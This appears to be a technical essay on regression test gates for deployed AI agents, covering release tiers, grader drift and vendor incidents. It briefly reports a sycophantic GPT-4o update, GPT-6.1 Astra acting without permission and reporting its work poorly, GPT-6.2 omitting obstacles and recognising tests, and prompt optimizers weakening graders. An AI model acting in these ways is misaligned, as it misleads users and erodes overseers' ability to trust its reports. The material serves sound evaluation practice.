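The weakest argument for removing a case is that it hasn't failed in a year. Training material from Anthropic illustrates this with an invented example about an insurer that uses a coding agent. Somebody shortens the agent's instructions and deletes a line about what it may write to logs. The line looks redundant because other checks already keep fields marked as personal data out of the logs. But an existing case fails, since the agent now logs a free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. Cases like this one pass for months and then fail when somebody edits the instructions, and a team that had removed them would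 have missed the problem.

So Song's argument is stronger, provided that a team can keep a case without running it every time. The team should retire a case only if the requirement has changed, the tool no longer exists or another case tests the same thing. It should then record who approved the removal and why, and keep the case in storage. Near-duplicates such as the five double-refund cases can all remain if the gate counts them as one group.

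### What to run on each change

Developers may edit the agent's instructions ten times a day, and they can't wait for the whole suite to run each time. Song divides the testing into four tiers.

| Tier | What the team runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ordinary code around the model, with canned model answers | Checks tool definitions, data formats and permissions |
| 2 | The candidate on 5% to 15% of the cases | Blocks a bad edit before it joins the main version |
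| 3 | The full suite, with synthetic variants, simulated conversations and attacks | Measures capability and reliability |
| 4 | The candidate and the baseline on protected cases, which developers can't tune against | Decides the release |

Tier 2 includes every safety case, every case for the requirement being changed, earlier regressions and a sample of routine requests. Song doesn't allow substituting a cheaper model, because models differ in how well they follow the same instructions.

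The 5% to 15% range won't work for a small suite. The retailer's 41 account-closure cases alone are about 20% of a 200-case suite, and the share of earlier regressions grows with every release if the team never removes any. When the team can't keep every safety case within the range, it should keep the cases and exceed the range. Song reports no running times or costs for the tiers.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) examines how well a subset of a suite's questions can predict the full score, using 574 past runs of an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of the agent's 519-question suite takes about three hours. The most accurate method chose each question based on the answers so far, and with 200 questions it estimated the full score to within about one point on average.

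They nevertheless deployed a simpler method, which sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal bands and took the middle question from each. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for a random selection.

These figures describe the total score, but a gate also has to catch individual failures. A random 200 of the 519 questions would miss a given broken question about 61% of the time. *CASPER* (2026) addresses this by grouping cases by behaviour and first running the groups that a change is most likely to break. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cuts the tokens used to test coding agents by 90%, but its subset is meant to replace the full suite only between periodic full runs.

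In April 2026, Anthropic found that a narrow selection of evaluations had missed a regression in Claude Code, its coding agent. It had instructed Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company shipped this instruction after weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction four days after the release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

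### Releasing to a few customers first

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a release sequence recommended by Ponduru. A new version is tested on replayed cases, then in a sandbox, and then in a canary release, which sends it a small share of real traffic while everyone else stays on the old version. An independent review and wider release follow. The team writes down beforehand what would make it roll back the new version.

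The retailer handles about 50,000 conversations a month. If it sends 5% of them to the candidate for three days, the candidate gets about 250. A failure that affects one conversation in 20 will almost certainly appear, but one that affects one in 5,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing. About ten of the 250 customers will ask to delete an account. The canary is therefore good at finding common failures that nobody thought to test for, but it can't replace the tests for rare and serious ones.

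Some failures also take time to appear. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning on every turn, but only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. The company took over a week to find the cause. The retailer's refunds may fail days after they appear to succeed, so a canary for the refund tool should run for at least as long as a refund takes to settle.

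Restoring the old version stops new failures but doesn't recover money already refunded or accounts already deleted. During the canary, the retailer can require a person to approve large refunds and keep every deleted account recoverable.

In Anthropic's training material, when a failure gets through the gate, the team that owned the incident writes the new case. The material suggests tracking how long this takes and comparing the number of regressions the suite catches with the number that reach production.

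### Who may loosen the gate

A developer whose release is late has an interest in lowering the floor. The developer may be right that the floor is too high, but someone else should decide. Song has a written rule that software that automatically rewrites prompts may not change the criteria used to score it. Such an optimizer will find whatever raises the score, and weakening a grader is often easier than fixing an agent. The same reasoning applies to people with a deadline.

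Anthropic's training material is less strict. The team that owns a change to the agent's configuration approves it, with the required pass rate as an automatic check. That is reasonable when the change passes, but if it fails, that team shouldn't also be able to edit the check.

At the retailer, anyone could propose a new case, and the suite's maintainers could admit it. Lowering a floor would need approval from the head of customer support, who is responsible for wrong refunds and gains little from an early release. The same approval should be required for merging two categories, retiring a case, running fewer trials or relaxing a grader, since each of these can let a failing candidate pass even if no floor is lowered. Anthropic separates some of these roles, with a dedicated team owning the core testing infrastructure while product teams and domain experts write most of the cases.

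The owner may have legitimate reasons to lower a floor, for example if mistakes have become less harmful or the original number was a guess. The owner should make that decision between releases and apply it to every later candidate. In Song's words, requirements don't change "because an implementation was failing them".

An exception is better when the problem concerns a single release. Suppose a candidate stops the double refunds but misses the order-status floor by one case. The head of support could approve its release with a written exception that names the failed case, gives the reason and expires at the next release. The floor stays the same, and the next candidate has to meet it. Frequent exceptions would weaken the gate, so the team should count them. Nobody should be able to grant an exception when a candidate breaks a zero-tolerance rule.

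Software needs to enforce these rules. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the rejected action. The retailer's deployment system should therefore refuse any version without a passing result or a signed exception. Anthropic's example script similarly protects the tests by copying them to a separate folder before the agent starts and removing them from the agent's working copy, so that the agent doesn't come across them.

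Rolling back to the previous version in an emergency shouldn't require any of these signatures. That version may fail the newest cases, and it would fail the gate if somebody proposed it today. But the team knows its faults, and the person on call needs to be able to restore it at any hour.

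## What happened where such gates were used

Few published works record a gate's results over successive runs. Maiorano does so for one marketing assistant over four weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained particular releases that went wrong, and in September 2026 OpenAI explained a release that it held back.

### One gate over 38 runs

Maiorano's assistant answers questions about marketing data. It runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and splits the work among eight agents, including one that screens incoming messages and one that does research. During the study, the assistant was in staging, an internal copy of the product that employees use before customers do. Whenever developers merged a change into the main version, a script ran the evaluation suite and computed five measures.

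| Measure | Limit | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed without a detected problem | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | 100% in every run |
| Time within which 95% of responses arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety cases passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

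The gate released a version that met all five limits and rolled back a version if any measure fell below 70% of its floor. For evidence coverage, which is the share of answers citing a source among those that need outside information, that cutoff was 56%. The gate sent all other versions to the developers for review.

The gate rolled back the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%. It released the other 36 and never sent one to review. (A team that copies the published pseudocode should correct it first. It treats a higher number as better for every measure, so as written it would roll back a version for responding in under 10.5 seconds.)

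Those two roll-backs are the only direct evidence that this gate stops bad versions. Earlier internal use had shown evidence coverage of 88% to 95%, so something had probably broken, but Maiorano doesn't say what, or how coverage reached 100% by the third run. The number of answers may also be tiny, since later runs scored 86% and 90%, which match 6 out of 7 and 9 out of 10.

Maiorano then recomputed the 38 decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have released every version, including the two it rolled back. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions. Evidence coverage was the only measure that missed its limit in any run, so a gate with only that measure would have made the same 38 decisions. Maiorano calls the two versions severe failures because they fell below the gate's own critical threshold, so the test shows which measure blocked releases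 but can't establish that those versions would have harmed users.

### More cases, same thresholds

The suite grew from 59 cases to 133 during the study, but the thresholds never rose. Maiorano had set the task-success floor 12 to 15 points below the assistant's usual score, partly to leave room for harder cases. As a result, none of the new cases blocked a release. In the last run, the assistant passed 131 of 133 cases, and the next version could have failed 24 of those and still met the floor.

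The safety floor was also loose. In 34 of the 36 released runs, the safety score was between 96% and 98%, and the other two runs used only 13 cases. The score was exactly 97% in all 18 runs with 59 or 86 cases, which suggests that the same few cases kept failing. Maiorano allows 5% for borderline requests, but a zero-tolerance rule for those cases would have blocked all 34 versions. It's hard to know how serious the failures were, because in 12 runs the log shows no problem in any case but a safety score below 100%, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

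The new cases seem to have helped the developers, even though they didn't affect the gate's decisions. Each time the suite grew, the score dropped and then recovered.

| Cases in the suite | Passed in the first run at that size | Passed in the best later run |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 81 | 86 |
| 88 | 84 | 88 |
| 106 | 99 | 106 |
| 133 | 127 | 131 |

Some of this is probably chance, since scores also fell between runs with no change in the number of cases. But the same pattern appeared four times, which could mean that developers were repairing the failures that new cases exposed, or that they had fixed only the exact questions in the suite.

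The study doesn't test whether learning from production failures works, because there were no customers. The new cases came from employees' sessions, reviews of blocked versions and prompts written to attack the assistant. Only two versions were blocked, both at the start, so most of the new cases must have come from the other two sources. Maiorano reports that no released version led to a later roll-back, but without customers, this only means that later versions passed the same gate.

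The gate was quick, with a typical run taking about four minutes for 59 cases and 13 minutes for 133, or roughly six seconds for each added case. The cases ran one after another, so running them in parallel would be faster. Running each of the 133 cases five times in sequence would take over an hour.

### Failures that the graders passed

Maiorano also checked the graders. Two people and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed 60 answers without knowing the gate's verdicts. The graders had failed 20 of these answers and passed 40. The study gives the model's counts, and the counts for the two people can be calculated from its agreement figures.

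| Reviewer | Accepted, of 40 that had passed | Accepted, of 20 that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 13 |
| First person | 34 | 14 |
| Second person | 36 | 18 |

The second person accepted 90% of both groups, so the graders' verdicts did not predict which answers this person would accept. The reasons the answers failed explain much of the disagreement. Sixteen of the 20 failed answers failed because they were too slow, which a reader can't see from the text, and the other four failed because of faults in routing or measurement.

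The nine answers that the graders passed but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected are more worrying. Some stopped partway through, some named product features that don't exist, and others gave a stock reply to a specific question or used the wrong language. Maiorano fairly describes the graders and the model judge as complementary, because each finds problems the other misses, but the judge wasn't part of the gate. The team needed a grader that could recognize wrong answers. Adding more cases like these wouldn't have helped, because these nine were already in the suite.

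The nine rejections don't imply that 22.5% of all passed answers were bad. Maiorano chose the sample to cover different kinds of question, and of the 40 passed answers in it, one person rejected only six and the other only four. The two also disagreed on 10 of the 60 answers.

### Faults planted on purpose

A more direct way to test a gate is to break the system deliberately and check whether the gate detects the fault. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, did this with a system that sorts support tickets into queues and decides which ones to escalate. One altered prompt biased how the system sorted tickets, and another removed important safety rules. Maiorano ran both, along with the original prompt, on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets. The policy check looked for violations such as asking a customer for a password.

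| Tickets | Prompt | Sorted correctly | Followed policy | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Original | 28.3% | 96.7% | Baseline |
| Customer support | Biased sorting | 35.0% | 88.3% | Rejected |
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | 35.0% | 0% | Rejected |
| IT | Original | 38.3% | 93.3% | Baseline |
| IT | Biased sorting | 37.3% | 91.5% | Rejected |
| IT | Safety rules removed | 40.0% | 0% | Rejected |

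The gate rejected all four versions. Sorting accuracy rose in three of them, including both versions with the safety rules removed, so a gate that measured only accuracy would have released those three. This is good evidence for checking policy separately from accuracy.

Maiorano's result is weaker evidence that the gate would catch the failures teams meet in practice. A developer could find a drop in compliance from 97% to zero by reading a few answers. Maiorano also knew what was broken, and the suite already measured it. Natural faults are often smaller and tend to appear where nobody has thought to measure.

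The experiment also had no harmless change as a control, so it can't show whether the gate lets good versions through. The published rate for the biased IT ticket prompt fits 5 violations in 59 tickets, compared with 4 in 60 for the original. If one extra violation was enough to reject a version, the gate would also block many good versions by chance.

Maiorano's data contain what looks like a natural fault. In a separate comparison, Maiorano tested an ordinary rewrite of the prompt three times per dataset, on 200 tickets each time. The rewrite added reminders about policy, yet average compliance fell from 97% to 89% on customer-support tickets and from about 96% to 87.5% on IT tickets. These drops are about as large as the one the planted bias caused on customer-support tickets. Maiorano discusses the rewrite's speed and accuracy but reports no gate decision for it.

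Comparing a candidate only with its baseline is also a problem when the baseline is poor. A simple classifier based on word frequencies sorted 88% of IT tickets correctly, while the language model averaged 39% with the original prompt. A candidate could pass this gate without anybody learning that a much older method works better.

### Three changes to Claude Code

For weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic published its explanation on April 23 and traced the complaints to three changes.

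| Change | In use | What tests had shown before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, with much shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | No sign of the bug |
| Text between tool calls limited to 25 words, and final answers usually to 100 | April 16 to April 20 | No regression over several weeks |

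Tests run before the first change detected a small loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted because long waits made the program seem frozen. When users objected, Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints the company restored the higher effort. Anthropic already had the test result and misjudged how much users would mind, so another test case wouldn't have prevented this. A quality floor agreed in advance might have helped, but somebody would still have had to choose it.

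The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. To catch the bug, a test would have to let a session go idle, resume it and continue for several turns. The test could move the clock forward instead of waiting an hour.

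The word limits caused the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 that only the broader evaluations found. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials, but a drop this small is hard to detect. Detecting a fall in pass rate from 90% to 87% nine times out of ten, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 1,900 trials of each version if results aren't paired by case. A suite like the retailer's would usually miss such a drop.

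The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its internal use reproduced the problems. The company says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible.

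InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems. This conflicts with Anthropic's account, which says that it measured a slight decline from the reduced effort. InfoQ also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. A team could watch for such a shift in its own logs without knowing which answers were wrong.

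Besides running the broad suite on every prompt change, Anthropic promised to test the effect of each line of the instructions by removing it, and to have more employees use the exact public version. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might trade away quality. The company tested its code-review tool on the changes behind the idle-session bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic is giving the tool access to more code. Its list of planned changes doesn't mention turning the three failures into test cases, though Anthropic may have done so.

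### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had met a similar problem a year earlier with GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It began releasing an update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

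According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had looked good in offline evaluations and in A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the basis of the positive results. None of the evaluations used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk and researching related problems.

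The A/B tests were a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and the A/B tests used the same kind of rating to judge the result. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so training could both make the model more sycophantic and improve its test results. OpenAI thinks the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

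Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That seems right for this release, but a vague feeling that something is off is difficult to use as a rule, because testers will have doubts about many good versions too. A team could instead require a hold whenever, say, two testers independently object, and then spend a day finding examples of what bothers them. It could add those examples to its test cases before any customer sees the model.

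OpenAI changed its release criteria after the withdrawal. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress. The company said it would now treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process. Of the cases here, this comes closest to turning a production failure into a permanent check. OpenAI published its account only days after the withdrawal, so the account includes no results from the new checks.

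### A release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI used behavioural tests to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. It announced on September 28 that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done.

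The details come from press accounts of a Wall Street Journal report. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal didn't name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It had also become less likely to slack off on difficult tasks. These results may be connected, since a model trained to persist may also persist when it should stop and ask.

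The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI blocked the model because of specific kinds of behaviour, despite the gain in persistence. The reports don't state the scores or thresholds, or whether OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the results. Jain said safety and alignment involve "a trade-off", which suggests that people used judgment for at least part of the decision.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI established stronger safeguards after scrapping GPT-6.1 and before releasing Astra. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems after separate security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off the systems' internet access.

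GPT-6.2 didn't clearly fix the problem with honest reporting. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, according to which the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The way GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of the two reasons for shelving it. Without GPT-6.1's scores, readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 improved on it or OpenAI accepted a similar weakness. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

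### Whether the loop reduces escapes

None of these sources contains a controlled comparison of teams or systems with and without the loop. The closest evidence comes from Wu's audit, which measured only repeats of known failures in one system, and Zhang's comparison with and without a gate, which counted broken benchmark cases, not failures that reached customers.

A test built from a failure should catch that failure if it returns. It is less certain that the whole practice makes an agent safer, because the time a team spends writing cases, running them and investigating false alarms could have gone to better tools, tighter permissions or closer monitoring. The benefit of the GPT-6.1 decision is also uncertain. OpenAI prevented whatever harm that version would have caused, but nobody can count the failures of a model that never reached the public.

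Counting escapes before and after a team adopts a gate wouldn't show whether the gate works either. The count may fall because the underlying model improved, or rise because the team started reading more transcripts. The retailer would need to count failures in a random sample of conversations, read the same way throughout, and would still have to separate the gate's effect from everything else that changed.

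A single team could run a fairer test on part of the loop. Suppose the retailer repairs 60 distinct, reversible failures in a year and also adds test cases for a random half of them. A year later, it searches the logs for all 60. Even if only 3 of the 30 failures with test cases have returned, compared with 9 of the 30 without, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time, so several teams would have to pool their results to get a firm answer. They should leave failures involving irreversible actions out of the experiment and write a test for each one.

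## How a gate drifts away from production

A test case that catches its failure today may stop catching it later, because the retailer's customers, policies, tools and graders change while the suite stays as the team wrote it. The result is gate drift, a growing mismatch between what the gate measures and what matters in production. The gate's score shows little sign of drift, so the team has to look for it elsewhere.

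### Customers start asking for different things

Suppose an agent handles order questions and billing disputes, and each makes up half of the suite. It gets 99% of order questions right and 85% of billing disputes.

| | Order questions | Billing disputes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | 50% | 50% | 92.0% |
| Traffic in spring | 90% | 10% | 97.6% |
| Traffic after a price change | 60% | 40% | 93.4% |

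The agent hasn't changed, and it still scores 92% on the suite. But the share of conversations that go wrong has risen from 2.4% to 6.6%. At 50,000 conversations a month, that is 3,300 failures instead of 1,200.

The usual symptom of drift is that complaints rise while every category's score stays flat. To check for it, the team can sort a random sample of 400 production conversations by category each month, which is enough to estimate a 10% share to within about three percentage points. The team should also count the conversations that fit no category, since those may need a new one.

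Weighting each category by its share of traffic gives a better estimate of overall accuracy, but it can't replace the separate floors. Account closures are about 4% of the retailer's traffic, so an agent that failed all of them would lose only about four points on a weighted score.

Weighting works in this example because the two pass rates describe ordinary requests. A suite built from failures doesn't provide such rates. The five double-refund cases made up 3% of the retailer's 166 cases, although the timeout behind them might affect one refund in 2,000. Before the repair, these cases made the agent look worse than it was. The agent now passes all five, but the team can't use that result to judge failures it hasn't found yet. The bias can go either way, so no standard correction can replace a random sample of real conversations.

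Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared the two at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, in *Screen Before You Serve*. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Simulation scores still identified the best and worst of four released versions, but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, one at least that strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

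Better evidence comes from a live test, in which a replacement model that the bank had screened in simulation raised the share of customers served without human help by 8.8 percentage points. So an unrealistic simulation can still help choose candidates, although testing only the winner can't show whether the simulation rejected a better model.

### Old cases require the wrong answer

A case written for the retailer's old 30-day return window blocks an agent that applies the current policy and passes one that applies the old policy. Passing an outdated agent is a real risk because models can still give old rules. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy. In its July run, researchers could classify 153 of the wrong answers that models gave without seeing the policy. Of those, 66% gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, so an equally old answer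 key would have marked them correct.

Public benchmarks also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that several tests of factual knowledge had received no systematic updates, though other papers cited two of them, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, more than 1,000 times in 2024.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the regression suite after any major update to the documents a system relies on. Rerunning it exposes a conflict only if the test environment contains the new documents. If the retailer's simulated policy page still shows 30 days, the agent gives the old answer and passes.

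A more reliable check is to label each case with the policy clause it depends on. When someone edits the clause, a script lists the cases to review. A second person should check the new answers, because updates can introduce mistakes. *AusClinBench* reversed the labels for a question on rheumatic fever, and so counted six correct answers as following another country's rules.

### Real tools change and simulated ones don't

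A tool's behavior can change even when its version is pinned. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks, and 7 of them changed their responses although the pinned versions stayed the same.

A team can also use this method to check whether a simulated tool still matches the real one. The team records a set of valid requests and the real tool's responses, removes fields such as timestamps, and later sends the same requests again. If the real tool now responds differently, the simulated one is out of date.

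Task scores can miss a change in an agent's tools. In one experiment, altered tools fed bad data into 15 of an agent's 16 tasks. Checking the tools first against recorded requests cut that to 9, but the agent's success rate was the same either way. The check can't detect a change that none of the recorded requests triggers.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same, according to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026). The paper describes a request to GitHub's tool server that creates a code repository and specifies only its name. Version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private, though in this case the description changed too. A team whose simulated tool follows version 1.4 could conclude that its agent keeps code private when the agent is publishing it in production under version 1.3.

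The team should therefore compare what each request does as well as what it returns. *ClawsBench* (2026) did this for simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services, using recordings from real accounts, and found and fixed 11 recurring types of bug.

*ClawEnvKit* (2026) acknowledges that real services change over time but argues that this doesn't affect the core skills its tests measure. That is reasonable for a benchmark of general ability, but the retailer needs to know whether its agent works with the refund service it uses today. The retailer could replay order lookups against the live system every week, and refund requests against the payment company's test system, where no real money moves. Between checks, the main sign of drift is an error code or field that appears in production logs but never in the suite's transcripts.

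### People change their minds about what is good

People's standards can also change while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) called this criteria drift. The study involved nine practitioners who used language models at work. The starting task was a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them.

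Each participant had up to 40 minutes to build automatic graders with a tool called EvalGen. It suggested criteria and wrote several possible graders for each, some in code and some as prompts for a model. Participants meanwhile marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the graders that agreed best with those marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. Another had to reconsider whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

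The study is small, and most participants worked on a task that wasn't their own, in a single session. It shows that people revise their standards within minutes, but not how far a team's standards move over a year.

Criteria drift complicates Song's rule that requirements shouldn't change because an implementation fails them. The participants who moved from "all" to "most" may have learned what they really wanted, or they may have lowered the standard to fit the model. The retailer's team should ask whether answers that pass only under the new standard would leave customers worse off.

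The team can detect criteria drift by mixing ten old transcripts into each review session without showing the earlier verdicts. If reviewers reverse several of those verdicts in the same direction, the team should write down the new rule and use it to regrade the labelled examples. Otherwise the automatic grader will keep applying a standard that the reviewers have abandoned.

### The provider replaces the grading model

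In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Grading severity shifted in all five pairs, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. The provider of one grader also withdrew access to it during the study.

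A newer grader can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a newer Qwen model graded research proposals more leniently than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. A newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so a person who read only the comments could easily have missed that the scores were nearly all the same.

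Keeping the old grader avoids these shifts for as long as the provider offers it, but the answers it grades keep changing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that graders trained on answers from weaker models did worse on answers from stronger ones. Picking the top grader from a public ranking is also risky, because no grader came first on every dataset in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

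When a score falls, the team needs to know whether the agent or the grader changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes regularly regrading a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes to the agent can't affect these old examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. The method recognized a real change of grading model in all 60 test runs.

Li also warns against repeating an ordinary statistical test each time a new result arrives, because doing so eventually raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on data where nothing had changed. Pooling everything into one score completely missed a mild decline confined to one category.

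### Recalibrating the grader and rescoring old versions

Suppose two people at the retailer label 100 stored transcripts, including many borderline ones, and agree that 70 are good and 30 are bad. The team then runs both graders on the same transcripts.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Good transcripts passed, of 70 | 67 | 60 |
| Bad transcripts passed, of 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected score for an agent that is right 95% of the time | 91.4% | 81.6% |

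Switching graders would make this agent appear almost ten points worse. The team should read the transcripts where the new grader disagrees with the human graders, since the rubric may be incomplete. For example, the new grader may reject replies that don't give a refund date, even though the retailer never required one. The team can revise the rubric using half of the transcripts and check the revision on the other half.

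If some difference remains, the team can correct a category's average:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − share of bad transcripts passed) ÷ (share of good transcripts passed − share of bad transcripts passed)

For the new grader, this gives (0.816 − 0.033) ÷ (0.857 − 0.033), or 95%. The estimate is rough, because passing 1 of 30 bad transcripts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The formula also doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, so it doesn't help with zero-tolerance rules or case-by-case comparisons.

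Sunkavalli's results show the same limit. Calibrating on 100 essays with human scores removed the apparent 133-point decline, but the graders' typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift needed about 100.

Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 grading calls before a team adopts a new grader. If the new grader is only stricter or more lenient than the old one, the team can calibrate it. If it ranks answers differently, the team should regrade everything or keep the old grader. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it.

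The team can then rescore earlier versions to keep their results comparable. The retailer has stored the transcript and final database state of every trial, so for a suite of 200 cases with five trials each, it runs the new grader on 1,000 stored records per version. This requires no new conversations but works only for some changes.

| What changed | How to make old results comparable |
|---|---|
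| The grading model or rubric | Regrade the stored trials |
| An answer key, with nothing else different for the agent | Regrade the stored trials |
| A policy page that the agent reads | Run the old version again |
| A simulated tool | Run the old version again |
| The weight of each category | Recalculate from the stored verdicts |

### Every candidate passes

A suite is saturated when it can no longer distinguish a good version from a slightly better or worse one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied saturation in 60 public benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% for those under two, so age explained only part of the saturation.

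Perfect scores are normal on a regression suite, but they don't show that two candidates are equally good. If a suite runs each of 200 cases once, an agent that fails one in 1,000 similar requests gets a perfect score about 82% of the time. An agent that fails five in 1,000 gets one about 37% of the time, though it would cause 200 more failures than the first agent in 50,000 such requests.

The team can check whether the suite still distinguishes between candidates by counting the cases on which the last five got different results. If there are none, it can run a deliberately weakened version of the agent, perhaps with an older model or a missing instruction. If that passes too, the suite needs harder cases. Perfect scores may also mean that developers have fitted the agent to these cases.

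### Exceptions become routine

Suppose the floor for refunds is 37 of 40, but six of the last ten releases scored 35 or 36 and shipped with signed exceptions. The effective floor is therefore 35. Each exception expired on time, so none looks alarming on its own, and the team notices the pattern only if it compares the written floor with the scores of the releases it shipped.

The team can then compare refund failures after those six releases with refund failures after the other four. If failures were no more common after the six, the floor may be too high and its owner can lower it openly. If they were more common, the owner should stop signing exceptions. If most of the exceptions concern the same case, that case may be faulty.

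### Using escapes to detect drift

The escape rate for a category is the number of failures in that category found in production after a version passed the gate, divided by the number of requests in that category. If the retailer finds 4 refund failures in 10,000 refund requests, the rate is 0.04%. Dividing by requests makes busy and quiet months comparable, and calculating a separate rate for each category keeps a change in the mix of requests from being mistaken for a decline in the agent's performance.

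The rate covers only failures that somebody finds. If customers report 4 failures, and they report one in ten, the true number is about 40. Better log searches that catch 90% of them would raise the count from 4 to 36 with no change in the agent. Anthropic's suggested comparison between regressions caught before and after release has the same weakness, since a team can improve its result by watching production less closely.

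The team should record each rate together with how it looked for failures, and estimate how many failures it misses. If it reads 2,500 random refund transcripts and finds 10 failures, only one of which a customer had reported, then complaints reveal roughly a tenth of refund failures.

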